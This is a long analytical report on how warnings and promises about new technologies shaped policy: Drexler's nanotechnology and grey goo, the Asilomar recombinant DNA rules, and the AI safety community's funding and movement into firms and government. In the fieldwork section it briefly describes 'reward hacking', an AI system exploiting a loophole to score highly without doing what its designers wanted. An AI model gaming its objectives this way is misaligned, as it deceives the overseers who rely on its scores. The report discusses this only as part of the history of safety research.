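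According to The New Atlantis, an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented companies in the field, told a reporter that the Alliance had approached Senator John McCain's staff to have the study removed. The Alliance's president nonetheless mocked those who blamed a "devious cabal". The companies sold, or hoped to sell, sunscreens, coatings and new materials. An official inquiry into Drexler's machines could have tied these products to grey goo in the public's mind, with little benefit to the companies. The lobbying looks more like self-interest than a misunderstanding of what Drexler had proposed.

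Some lawmakers took Drexler's larger vision seriously. Representative Michael Burgess spoke on the House floor of moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". The New Atlantis, which sympathised with Drexler, concluded that politicians thought they were funding his version of nanotechnology. One or two speeches are not enough to establish that, but his vision evidently had some effect on people who voted for the money.

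Congress kept a small part of the warning. The same act ordered a study of whether the country needed standards or guidelines for "self-replicating nanoscale machines or devices" and for their release into nature, although Congress had dropped the study of whether the manufacturing technology behind such machines was possible. The act also listed the use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity" among the concerns that the programme should consider.

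### The exchange with Smalley

Two days before the signing, *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, published four letters between Drexler and Richard Smalley. Smalley, a chemist at Rice University in Houston, had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules, and had campaigned for a national research programme for a decade. He wrote that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 was "the trigger event" for his own work in the field. By 2003 he thought that assemblers were impossible and that talk of their dangers threatened public support.

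Smalley argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers, that enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, work without them, and that his machines would position whole reactive molecules whose atoms were already bonded to their neighbours.

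Smalley took up the comparison with enzymes, writing that they work in water and that nothing that works only in water can make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. He argued that a machine that worked without water would need chemistry that nobody knew. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the reactants together and keep out unwanted molecules, which would prevent most side reactions. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause some reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one.

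So they disagreed about how many reactions a machine can direct by position alone, and neither had an experiment that could settle the question. Smalley ended by saying that he had spoken to about 700 schoolchildren and read thirty of their essays, nearly half of which assumed self-replicating robots were possible. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler, and he asked other chemists to help reassure them.

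*Bounding an emerging technology* (Kaplan and Radin, 2011) examines this exchange and later accounts of it to explain how a wide range of uncertainties about nanotechnology came to look like a dispute between two men. Part of the explanation is the role of "para-scientific media", publications that are closely tied to scientific journals but also address other kinds of expert. Writers in *Chemical & Engineering News*, for example, can lend a dispute scientific weight without putting the arguments through journal review.

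Drexler and Smalley each used the magazine for what sociologists call boundary work, the effort to separate real science from everything else. Drexler presented his proposals as established physics that opponents had misrepresented, while Smalley placed them in "a pretend world". Kaplan and Radin argue that the magazine's staff also did boundary work by recruiting the two men and reducing the matter to two opposed views, which attracted readers and influenced policy and research agendas. The editors had asked whether assemblers were "physically possible", which left little room for the view that some parts were plausible and others hopeless.

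The letters settled very little about chemistry but did more to settle who could speak for the field. Smalley's advantages included a Nobel Prize, the last word and an audience of fellow chemists. The Foresight Institute tried to use the publicity for its own side, and its *Smalley/Drexler debate MNT in C&E News cover story* announced that Smalley had failed to defend national policy. But Drexler had been an outsider for years. López recalls that in 1996 a *Scientific American* writer likened his work to Jules Verne's. Congress had finished with the bill before the letters appeared, so they cannot explain the loss of the feasibility study and are better read as a public version of a decision that had already gone against Drexler.

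### What happened to the assembler and the goo

The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, delivered its review in 2006. Congress had asked only about self-assembly, but the Council's committee chose also to consider manufacturing systems that could build complex things with molecular precision. This gave Drexler's ideas some of the consideration that the final bill had denied them. The committee found that his arguments used accepted science but described devices that nobody could yet make. It placed the arguments outside mainstream science and engineering, and compared them to Konstantin Tsiolkovski's 1903 paper on space travel. It could not reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems might become.

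This was far from Smalley's verdict that the idea was impossible. The committee cited an experiment in which researchers had carried out every step of a simple organic reaction with the tip of a microscope, and it recommended funding further experiments that linked the theory to practice. It also wrote that the arguments did not yet amount to a research plan. Foresight's headline, *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, was accurate but made a cautious report sound like an endorsement. Nobody has built a factory of the kind Drexler described.

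In June 2004 Drexler himself called grey goo "an obsolete distraction". He and Chris Phoenix had argued in a technical article that factories which do not copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a reason to do the hard work of building a runaway replicator. He did not say that physics ruled out such a replicator. He still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits without the risks, but he regretted the catchy name and wished he had described a desktop machine "with a fan, small rubber feet" sooner. He now said the main danger was deliberate use of the technology, including to make weapons, while states and companies competed.

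Drexler said that his warning about grey goo had damaged the case for the technology's benefits. Jones agrees that fear of grey goo gave mainstream scientists a strong reason to argue in public that Drexler's vision was impossible. The warning and the promised factories in *Engines of Creation* both depended on the same machine, so anyone who calmed the public by denying that the machine could exist was also denying that the factories could be built.

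### Official risk work turns to particles

Others were meanwhile worried about a much more ordinary risk, that nanoscale particles already in consumer products might be harmful because of their small size. The ETC Group, a small Canadian organisation that had campaigned against genetically modified crops, called for a worldwide moratorium for this reason in *No Small Matter II* (2003). In Britain, Prince Charles joined the debate, and the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering for a study. Their 2004 report called for public discussion before positions hardened.

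American agencies took the same direction. The federal institute for workplace safety set up a nanotechnology centre in 2004 to study how particles affect workers, according to the National Research Council. At Rice, Smalley's university, a federally funded centre began with useful applications and then moved into the toxicity of fullerenes. Its researchers came to treat safety as a property that chemists could design into a material, which made it a subject scientists could build careers on. Congress had mentioned self-replicating machines under the heading of responsible development, but when the National Research Council reviewed responsible development, it concentrated on the environment, health and safety. The clause about the machines is still in the US Code, according to GovInfo, the government's publishing service.

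According to the theory of expectations, one reason for this shift is that toxicologists already had methods and laboratories for studying particles, but had no assemblers to test. A plainer reason is that the particles existed, and people were putting them on their skin. A safety agency with limited money was right to begin there, and would probably have done so even if Drexler had been a tenured professor of chemistry. The particle research also began with other people's fears, so not all of it was a weakened version of his concerns.

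### Did scientists rob the visionaries?

Drexler's supporters often describe this history as a theft, in which mainstream scientists took the word "nanotechnology" and the excitement around it from him, used both to get funding, and then excluded him. The New Atlantis came close to this view when it claimed that nobody would have heard of nanotechnology without him.

Jones thinks the story is too simple because it treats many sciences as one. Precision engineers, semiconductor physicists, chemists and specialists in strong materials all had their own leaders, methods and successes long before the initiative. When governments attached money to the new word, researchers in these fields had good reason to use it for their work. Fields with more promises than results also gained credibility from being grouped with those that already had products, and the latter gained some glamour.

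Jones also finds causes outside science. Large American and British companies had cut back the laboratories that once connected basic research with industry, and universities were under pressure to produce patents and new firms. Businesses and government agencies wanted a "new new thing" to follow biotechnology and the internet, and they spoke of a race that rich countries might lose to China. On this account, scientists joined nanotechnology as a political project more than they created it.

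Jones draws on his experience advising a funding agency and says that he made no systematic study, but his observations fit the other evidence well. The British programme of 1988 suggests that governments would have paid for research at the nanoscale in any case. Jones's account also explains the breadth of the American programme better than theft does, because scientists who joined it were mostly continuing their own work. Yet he calls it "a serious mistake" to leave Drexler out, as some popular histories do. Drexler made the word famous, and without him Congress would probably not have legislated about self-replicating machines.

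### Promise and warning by the four questions

| Question | Promise: molecular manufacturing | Warning: self-replicating machines |
|---|---|---|
| What did the originators demand, and of whom? | A coordinated engineering effort and an independent review, from the US government and its scientists | Early study of the dangers, from society; vigorous research, from the US and its allies |
| Who adopted the idea? | Congress and federal agencies, joined by established fields and companies | Congress, in part of one act |
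| Which demands survived? | The forecast of an industrial revolution, without the engineering effort | Early study of risks, mostly of toxic particles |
| What did the adopter use the idea to justify? | Spending on many kinds of research, for the sake of national competitiveness | Research on health, the environment and ethics |

Officials diluted Drexler's promise by keeping the name and the grand forecast but leaving out the molecular assembler, the machine that was supposed to make the forecast come true. They wanted new industries, whereas Drexler wanted a particular technology that he thought would transform the world. Congress did something similar in the final bill, keeping a feasibility study but changing its subject from molecular manufacturing, whose feasibility was in doubt, to self-assembly.

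The warning is harder to classify. Congress took it up in words, and the mention of self-replicating machines is unusual enough to suggest Drexler's influence, perhaps by way of Joy. The general demand to study consequences early has another likely source, the Human Genome Project's existing programme on ethical, legal and social issues. In practice, officials did little work on the specific warning, so it was also diluted. It was not inverted, because an official who cited the dangers of nanotechnology as a reason to fund more of it would have been repeating Drexler's own argument.

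After June 2004 Drexler no longer wanted officials to spend time on grey goo, so their neglect of it was not a loss by his standards. A fairer complaint would be that the risk work concentrated on accidental harm from particles, while Drexler had come to fear that people might cause harm deliberately.

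## Genetic engineering: Asilomar and the rules that followed

Unlike Drexler, who warned officials about machines that nobody knew how to build, the biologists who raised the alarm about genetic engineering in the early 1970s were worried about experiments that they and their colleagues were about to do. Most of them worked at leading universities. Their ideas reached officials easily because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the agency that turned their proposals into official rules, already funded much of their research.

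### The pause of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources. They usually put it into a bacterium, which copies the new piece every time it divides. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer class about a plan to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the class, telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how Berg then consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment. Donald Fredrickson became director of the NIH in 1975, so he wrote this history as a participant.

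By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, at two Californian universities, had an enzyme that cut DNA so that pieces from different organisms could stick together. When Boyer described the method at a conference that June, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger, and the academy asked Berg to do so. He and ten others, including Boyer and Cohen, published their response in *Science* in July 1974.

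In their 1974 letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other joined genes from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself, such as the small rings of DNA found in bacteria. They also asked the NIH director to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

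The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause on recombinant DNA experiments the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and reports that everyone observed it. Compliance was easier because the pause covered only some of the experiments, it lasted about seven months, and the field was small. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist, told Michigan Public (2025) that so few people did such work in the 1970s that scientists could more or less keep it under control.

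### What the meeting decided

The meeting took place from February 24 to 27, 1975, at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. It had 155 participants, including 21 journalists, according to *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues. Most of the others were doing recombinant DNA research, planned to do it or knew about its hazards. The lawyer Harold Green recalled in *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking* that he was one of five nonscientists the organisers had invited.

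David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the participants on the first morning that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. For three days agreement looked unlikely. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted the pause to end without the detailed restrictions that a working group had drafted. On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained that laboratories could face lawsuits over accidents, and that even the secretary of labor might write the rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to unite. The organisers spent the night drafting a statement, and the next day only four or five people voted against it.

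The final version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), rests mainly on the principle that scientists should estimate how dangerous an experiment might be and match their precautions to that estimate. The organisers set out four levels of precaution.

| Estimated risk | What the experiment might produce | Main precautions |
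|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess accurately and expect to be very small | No eating, drinking or smoking in the laboratory; prompt disinfection |
| Low | New organisms that are unlikely to be more infectious or harder to treat | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth; access for laboratory staff only |
| Moderate | Organisms with a significant potential to cause disease or disrupt ecosystems | Gloves; air pressure that keeps germs in; weakened bacteria |
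| High | Organisms that could do severe harm | Air locks and showers; treatment of exhaust air and waste; rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The meeting's most original idea was "biological containment". The British biologist Sydney Brenner argued for using weakened strains of bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do little harm. The organisers also listed experiments that nobody should yet do at any level of containment, including copying the DNA of highly dangerous germs and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. They described all of this as provisional, and said precautions should be strictest at first and change as scientists learned more.

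### From the statement to the guidelines

The NIH had set up its advisory committee in October 1974, less than three months after Berg's letter. The committee first met the day after Asilomar and adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Full guidelines followed in June 1976.

The NIH's rules were more exact than the scientists' proposal, contrary to what the certainty trough predicts. The NIH kept four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and added three levels of biological containment. The second biological level required that, on average, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. The third required scientists to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals. In this report's terms, the NIH absorbed the proposal. It was trying to solve the same problem as the scientists, and specialists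 dominated its committee until late 1978, when the government added fourteen members, six of whom were not biologists.

The guidelines had a narrower reach than a law. They originally bound only researchers with NIH funding, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress. Other federal agencies soon imposed them on the research they supported, and most companies chose to comply. A 1980 Senate bill would have required companies and other privately funded laboratories to at least report their work, but Congress did not act on it.

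Scientists sometimes broke the rules when the potential reward was large. Toumey (2005), in *Narratives for Nanotech*, describes how Charles Thomas, who had served on the committee that wrote the guidelines, used genetic material that the NIH had not yet certified while trying to make insulin at Harvard, and had to stop. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, records a breach in another effort to clone the insulin gene, at the University of California, San Francisco.

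The NIH then relaxed the rules in stages. In 1977 specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to become a dangerous gut infection. The NIH eased its requirements at the end of 1978 and twice more in 1980. In July 1981 it exempted K-12, which was used in about 80 per cent of all experiments, and a few other organisms. Baltimore and a colleague proposed making the whole code voluntary, but in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that institutions with NIH funding still had to follow.

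This large retreat did not dilute the ideas of Asilomar, because its organisers had said from the start that precautions should loosen if the danger proved smaller than they feared.

### What the meeting left out

In 2015 Sheila Jasanoff, Krishanu Saha and Benjamin Hurlbut argued in *CRISPR Democracy* (*Issues in Science and Technology*) that the Asilomar organisers had explicitly excluded ethics and the deliberate misuse of biology from the conference. This slightly overstates the exclusion of ethics, since the organisers' own report lists "ethical and legal concerns" among the conference's five subjects. In practice, the conference dealt with ethics mainly in a few hours with the lawyers. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own, but the conference never formally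 discussed the letter.

Weapons seemed to be somebody else's responsibility, because many countries had signed a treaty against biological weapons in 1972. The NIH committee gave the same reason in 1982 for not adding a ban on weapons work to the guidelines. When the Asilomar meeting took place, the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret weapons programme, and members of its delegation were involved in it, according to Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. A ban in the American guidelines would hardly have stopped them, but discussing weapons at Asilomar might have made the other participants less confident that the treaty was enough.

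Commercial use was a more awkward omission. The conference statement has one sentence on industry, medicine and farming, which predicts that "serious problems may arise" when people use the technique on a large scale. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's methods in November 1974, while the pause was in force. Cobb writes that Berg was horrified to learn of it a few weeks before the conference, and that the whole effort would have looked self-serving if the news had come out. Stanford said that holding the patent would help it enforce safety, but Yi finds little evidence that it did. Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, in 1976.

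These choices affected what governments regulated. The NIH had rules for keeping organisms inside a laboratory but few for companies that wanted to release them. In the 1980s the Reagan administration decided to regulate the products of genetic engineering under existing laws rather than regulate the process itself. Jasanoff and colleagues see this as a result of the way Asilomar had defined the risk, and add that activists had to sue to obtain the environmental reviews that the law already required for modified crops. The Reagan administration disliked new regulation of almost any kind, so it might well have made the same choice without Asilomar, though the scientists had given it a respectable reason for doing so.

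### Restraint or self-protection?

According to Luis Campos, a historian who helped to organise the 2025 anniversary meeting, some people remember the first Asilomar as a model of responsible self-government, others as a needless burden on science, and others as an elite's attempt to escape regulation (reported in Cernea Clark, 2025, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*).

Berg held the first view, writing in 2008 that the conference had allowed geneticists to push research to its limits without endangering public health. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* adds that three decades of research had not accidentally caused a new epidemic. But this is equally good evidence for the second view, since there would also have been no epidemic if the danger had never existed. The record does show that scientists stopped when asked,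 accepted costly precautions, and dropped many of them only after studying the bacteria.

Critics mainly object to who made the decisions. Jasanoff and colleagues argue that the scientists reduced a broad public question to the risks they knew best, so everyone else had to defer to them. They quote Senator Edward Kennedy, who said that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, thinks that the approach protected scientists' autonomy for a while but eventually led to "reactive distrust". Official risk research on nanotechnology narrowed the question in a similar way when it settled on toxic particles.

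The critics also say the scientists wanted to head off legislation, and the evidence for this is good. Cobb, who admires much about the meeting, says its participants accepted rules because they feared the government would impose harsher ones. It is less certain that they succeeded. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, some of which would have licensed laboratories or stopped the research altogether, but none passed. The National Library of Medicine blames divisions in Congress, where some members wanted penalties and others trusted scientists or preferred to leave the matter to local governments. The existence of working guidelines must have made it easier to do nothing. Fredrickson also had a practical reason to prefer guidelines, which he could revise quickly. The repeated changes after 1978 would have been much slower if each had needed an act of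 Congress.

Susan Wright, who compared American and British policy, argues in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (Wright 2016, first published in the 1990s) that social interests, notably those of governments, companies and scientists, settled the controversy, rather than the solution of technical problems. The timing gives her some support. Genentech and its rivals were growing quickly while the NIH was loosening its rules, and in 1980 the Supreme Court allowed patents on engineered organisms. Yet the order of the changes also fits the technical explanation, since the NIH first relaxed the rules for K-12, the strain that scientists understood best. Wright's account is most persuasive about the choice of questions. The Falmouth specialists answered the question posed at Asilomar by showing that one bacterium was unlikely to cause an epidemic, but their finding could not settle who ought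 to own the technology or where companies should be free to use it.

### Cambridge, Massachusetts

In 1976, a dispute in Cambridge tested whether an ordinary local government could handle the kind of decision that the scientists had kept to themselves. Harvard was planning a laboratory at the P3 level, the second strictest. (The National Library of Medicine dates the hearings to 1977, but Toumey quotes the mayor's attack on the project from June 1976.) The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, asked, "Who the hell do the scientists think they are", and objected that they spent taxpayers' money on research that taxpayers could not question. The universities and their neighbours had long quarrelled over property and taxes, and the hearings humiliated the Harvard scientists.

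The city council stopped the work for several months while a board of residents, none of them specialists in recombinant DNA, heard from scientists on both sides. Early in 1977 the board recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards, and the council wrote this into a local law. The law covered all recombinant research in the city, so it also applied to private laboratories that no federal agency could punish. By 1981 six cities in three states had similar laws.

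The amateurs understood the problem, allowed the work and filled a gap in the federal rules, although defenders of self-regulation had feared that they would be frightened and stifle research. They did not drive the industry away either, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. The laws that city councils passed also contradict the National Library of Medicine's account, which says that none of the federal, state or local proposals became law and concludes that the scientific community regulated itself.

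The case is also a little awkward for the critics, because bringing in the public did not by itself widen the debate. Vellucci's complaint was about power and money, but the residents' board mostly considered whether the laboratories were safe. This was much the same question the scientists had asked, and after hearing the evidence the board gave much the same answer.

### Modified crops in Europe

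Crops are a harder case because farmers grow them in the open and people eat them. According to Jasanoff and colleagues, the scientists at Asilomar did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms because they felt unable to assess the risks reliably. In 1990 the European Community adopted one directive on work with modified organisms in closed facilities and another on their deliberate release. The second required an assessment of risks to health and the environment before anyone planted a modified crop.

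Even this broader approach did not settle opinion. Shipments of modified soya began arriving from America in 1996, and soon protesters were destroying trial plots and shops were withdrawing products. From 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved no new modified crops, although its scientific advisers had found several candidates safe. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay had broken trade rules, but the ruling did little to change opponents' minds.

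Jasanoff and colleagues explain the resistance as a return of everything Asilomar had excluded, such as patents, effects on farmers, crop diversity and the power of companies like Monsanto. A committee's finding that seeds are safe to eat will not win over people who object to a company's control of them. The industry's own promises may have added to the resistance. Brown (2003) argues in *Hope Against Hype* that extravagant claims for biotechnology also inflate fears about it.

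A rival explanation is that Europeans had a particular reason to distrust officials who said a new food was safe. In March 1996, after years of official reassurance, British ministers admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. This helps explain, as the critics' account does not, why Americans ate the same crops under narrower rules with much less protest. Benefits mattered too. Patients on both sides of the Atlantic accepted insulin from engineered bacteria because they could see what it did for them, even though scientists had developed it under the same limited idea of risk.

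European governments eventually conceded part of the critics' point. Since 2015, EU member states have been able to ban the growing of an approved crop for reasons such as farm policy or land use, without showing that the crop is dangerous. More than half soon did so.

### Asilomar as a model

Scientists worried about a new technology, including AI researchers, have often invoked Asilomar. Katja Grace's case study of the 1975 conference, written for Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, considered among other things the scientists' fear of lawsuits and legislation and the size of their field. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers, company heads and others to the same conference centre, where they drew up the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. The organisers kept only principles that at least 90 per cent of the participants supported. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was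 among the signatories.

The 2017 meeting borrowed the place and name of the 1975 one, and the idea that a field's leading figures should meet before disaster strikes. Its principles cover subjects that the biologists had avoided, including weapons, human values and the sharing of economic benefits. But nobody had paused any work, and the principles contain nothing as definite as a ten-litre limit. One is that developers should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards", without defining those standards or setting consequences for developers who ignore them. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018 in a resolution that imposed no duties, a clear example of what MacKenzie would call generic use. Critics made the same complaint about participation as Hurlbut and his colleagues had made about 1975. Jack Stilgoe and Andrew Maynard, who study the governance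 of new technology, called in the *Guardian* for "messy, democratic discussions" about AI. AI companies' later pledges to pause under stated conditions are closer to the letter of 1974, because the companies would have to stop work if those conditions were met.

The organisers of the fiftieth anniversary meeting, "The Spirit of Asilomar", tried to answer the old criticisms. In February 2025 they brought about 300 people to the site, including social scientists, artists, Indigenous representatives and many younger researchers. Kosmehl (2025), a campaigner from Save Our Seeds, attended on a grant. The agenda this time included biological weapons, along with AI, the release of organisms into the environment and "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules, against which our bodies might have no defence. With so many subjects, the participants could not produce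 one statement, so they published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed the support of only a tenth of those present.

Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) uses Austin's theory of language to criticise the outcome of the 2025 meeting. The scientists of 1975 made a promise about their own conduct, which the NIH could turn into a rule, whereas the entreaties of 2025 were requests to other people and bound nobody. On this view, the new format was more honest about disagreement but let everyone put off responsibility. Cobb, who took part, is more forgiving and describes the entreaties as beginnings. He also lists what the second meeting left out, including the editing of human embryos and experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The organisers had wanted to discuss the virus experiments, but the participants focused on other topics.

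The contrast between promises and requests is useful but overstated. Berg and his colleagues also made requests in 1974, and the NIH acted on one of them within three months, before the Asilomar meeting. They had addressed it to a specific official who could grant it and who controlled the money most of the field depended on. According to Cobb, even the most detailed appeals of 2025 are only implicitly addressed to people with power. The right person to ask would also be harder to find now because, as Imperiale points out, the tools have become cheap and are used almost everywhere.

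## Fieldwork and interviews: how people and ideas moved into firms and government

Historians know about Asilomar and the American nanotechnology programme mainly from documents and from what participants remembered years later. In AI, social scientists have watched safety researchers as they moved into companies and government offices, and have interviewed them, their critics and the officials they met. These studies are small, and several of their authors are close to one side or the other, but they record details that official documents usually omit, such as who paid an adviser's salary.

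### Inside the AI safety community

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of technology, began the best-known of these studies in 2022 with four colleagues from Princeton University. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, had just set up the Future Fund, which paid for work on AI risk and other causes popular with effective altruists. Ahmed had met people with these interests for years as a graduate student at Berkeley. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that they were a close-knit group outside the mainstream and that she wanted to see what sudden funding would do for them. Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt that November and the fund closed, but the community kept growing.

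The Princeton group asked how the community sustains itself and examined four practices: online community-building, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as ethnography, the close observation of a group in its own setting, although much of that setting consisted of websites.

Researchers post their work on LessWrong and on the more selective Alignment Forum, where they get comments much faster than they would from a journal. According to Transformer's late-2025 article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, people must earn the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, and a job in alignment research is not enough. The effective altruist careers organisation 80,000 Hours lists vacancies for people who want such a job. Ahmed said in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink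 that the list had grown to include posts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government.

Forecasters put dates and probabilities on events such as the arrival of AI that can match people at most tasks, and websites combine their guesses into one figure. A figure is easier to repeat than the argument behind it. Hendrix recalls that Senator Chuck Schumer, at one of his forums on AI, asked participants in turn for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to a catastrophe. A single number leaves out any conditions the forecaster attached to it, which is the kind of loss the certainty trough predicts.

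Research papers turned the community's fears into work that a laboratory could fund. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the technical agenda to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which restated philosophers' worries about superintelligence as five engineering problems. These included "reward hacking", in which a system finds a loophole that earns it a high score without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, which is still a main line of alignment research. This follows the promise-requirement cycle, but with a warning in place of the promise. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, went on to co-found Anthropic, and his co-author Paul Christiano later ran AI safety work for the US government.

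Prize competitions drew in outsiders. In September 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its estimates of the danger from AI. Sceptics could enter, but they had to address the fund's question and argue in terms of its probabilities.

The study has two main limits. Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine rival communities, so the study cannot show whether AI ethics researchers or economists rely any less on friends, forums and sympathetic funders. Ahmed is also an open critic of the movement, though she describes the people she interviewed generously. She told Overthink that most were "very earnest", and that not all called themselves effective altruists or believed in longtermism.

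### A community or a meeting place?

Ahmed and her colleagues treat AI safety as one community whose members carry its beliefs into new jobs. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for a sociology conference in August 2026, instead describes AI safety as a "space between fields", where universities, AI firms, non-profits and governments exchange people, money and prestige without having to agree on much.

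The paper combines three small studies. The first examines how selected safety experiments make a speculative danger tangible, for example by producing a small version of it in a laboratory. The second maps co-authorship and finds that a few people with mixed credentials link academia to the companies. The third examines job advertisements, in which employers have to describe the ideal candidate for work that nobody has clearly defined. The researchers chose the experiments and papers by judgement, so the results are better evidence of how the connections work than of how common they are.

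The two accounts have different implications for government. A ministry that recruits from a community probably acquires the community's convictions along with its skills, while one that recruits from a meeting place may get someone who deals well with all the parties but has no strong loyalty to any. Each description fits some people, and a person can move from the first to the second over a career.

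Galanos's doctoral thesis at Edinburgh, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), draws on interviews with 25 AI specialists in the United Kingdom between 2017 and 2019 and on documents going back to the 1950s. Galanos concluded that few specialists had taken part in the debates that shaped public opinion and government policy, and that famous people with no technical training in AI had done more to present it as a solution to everything or as the end of humanity.

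The specialists complained that hype led people to expect or fear more than they could deliver, but many admitted to exaggerating a little to win grants. Brown and Michael had heard much the same from scientists working on animal transplants. Galanos also found that hype tends to move from one social group to another when people expect it to fade. The interviews took place before ChatGPT and before governments began hiring safety researchers, and specialists have an interest in saying that officials should listen to them. Still, the government could have consulted them, and it got its picture of AI largely from other people.

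### Jobs, grants, fellowships and loans

Most people moved by taking a job. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, received about twenty times as many applications in 2025 as three years earlier, according to Transformer. Its graduates can go to companies, non-profits or government. Christiano left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose project on testing models became the separate organisation METR. In 2024 he joined the government's new AI Safety Institute. METR's founder and several of its researchers also came from leading AI companies.

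People who joined companies could not always speak freely. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers before publication, mostly to see how they would look. A former researcher there said that claims about how good AI would be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its drawbacks. The article names neither source, and both remarks may come from the same person, but they describe how a company can dilute an idea without disagreeing with it, by hiring people who hold the idea and then discouraging them from publishing the inconvenient parts.

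Philanthropic grants support much of the work outside companies. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI. Transformer, which reports the figure, gets most of its own funding from Coefficient. Ahmed told Hendrix that the Future Fund had also paid for computer science professors to take a term off teaching. She said the professors saw this as an ordinary grant and did not ask what the donors believed, and that people on the movement's forums had advised each other not to mention the movement's role in their projects. She wants researchers to disclose such support, as she thinks they should with tobacco industry money.

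Policy fellowships place specialists as advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies that could not otherwise afford them. A sponsor pays each specialist's salary for a year or two. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy has funded, runs a fellowship programme for AI and biotechnology. Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, told Hendrix that non-profits linked to effective altruism and longtermism spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, but did not explain how he arrived at the figure.

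Technology companies use the same route, and Google and Microsoft have helped pay for congressional staff who worked on AI. One trade association also spent $25 million on a single advertising campaign about the benefits of AI. Unlike advertising, fellowships place people in the offices where staff write bills.

Employers can also lend staff to the government. Stanford lent Reich, a political philosopher, to the US AI Safety Institute from April 2024 to January 2025, under a law that lets outside bodies pay for federal staff (Reich 2025, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*). He was roughly the fifth person to arrive. Congress had never voted the institute any money, and he compared its budget to "couch change". He said one of his main qualifications was that he cost the government nothing.

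Reich had also sat on the board of GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew. A map of the network would place him next to Christiano, who started at the institute on the same day, but it would not show whether the people on it agree. Reich is a well-known critic of philanthropy and has argued in print that large foundations are in tension with democracy.

### What counts as capture

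Critics often describe these connections as regulatory capture, which usually means that an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to regulate it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) uses the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's broader definition, which covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. It also gives the most common explanation for capture in new technologies, which is that officials know they lack expertise and turn to experts, who usually have a stake in the outcome.

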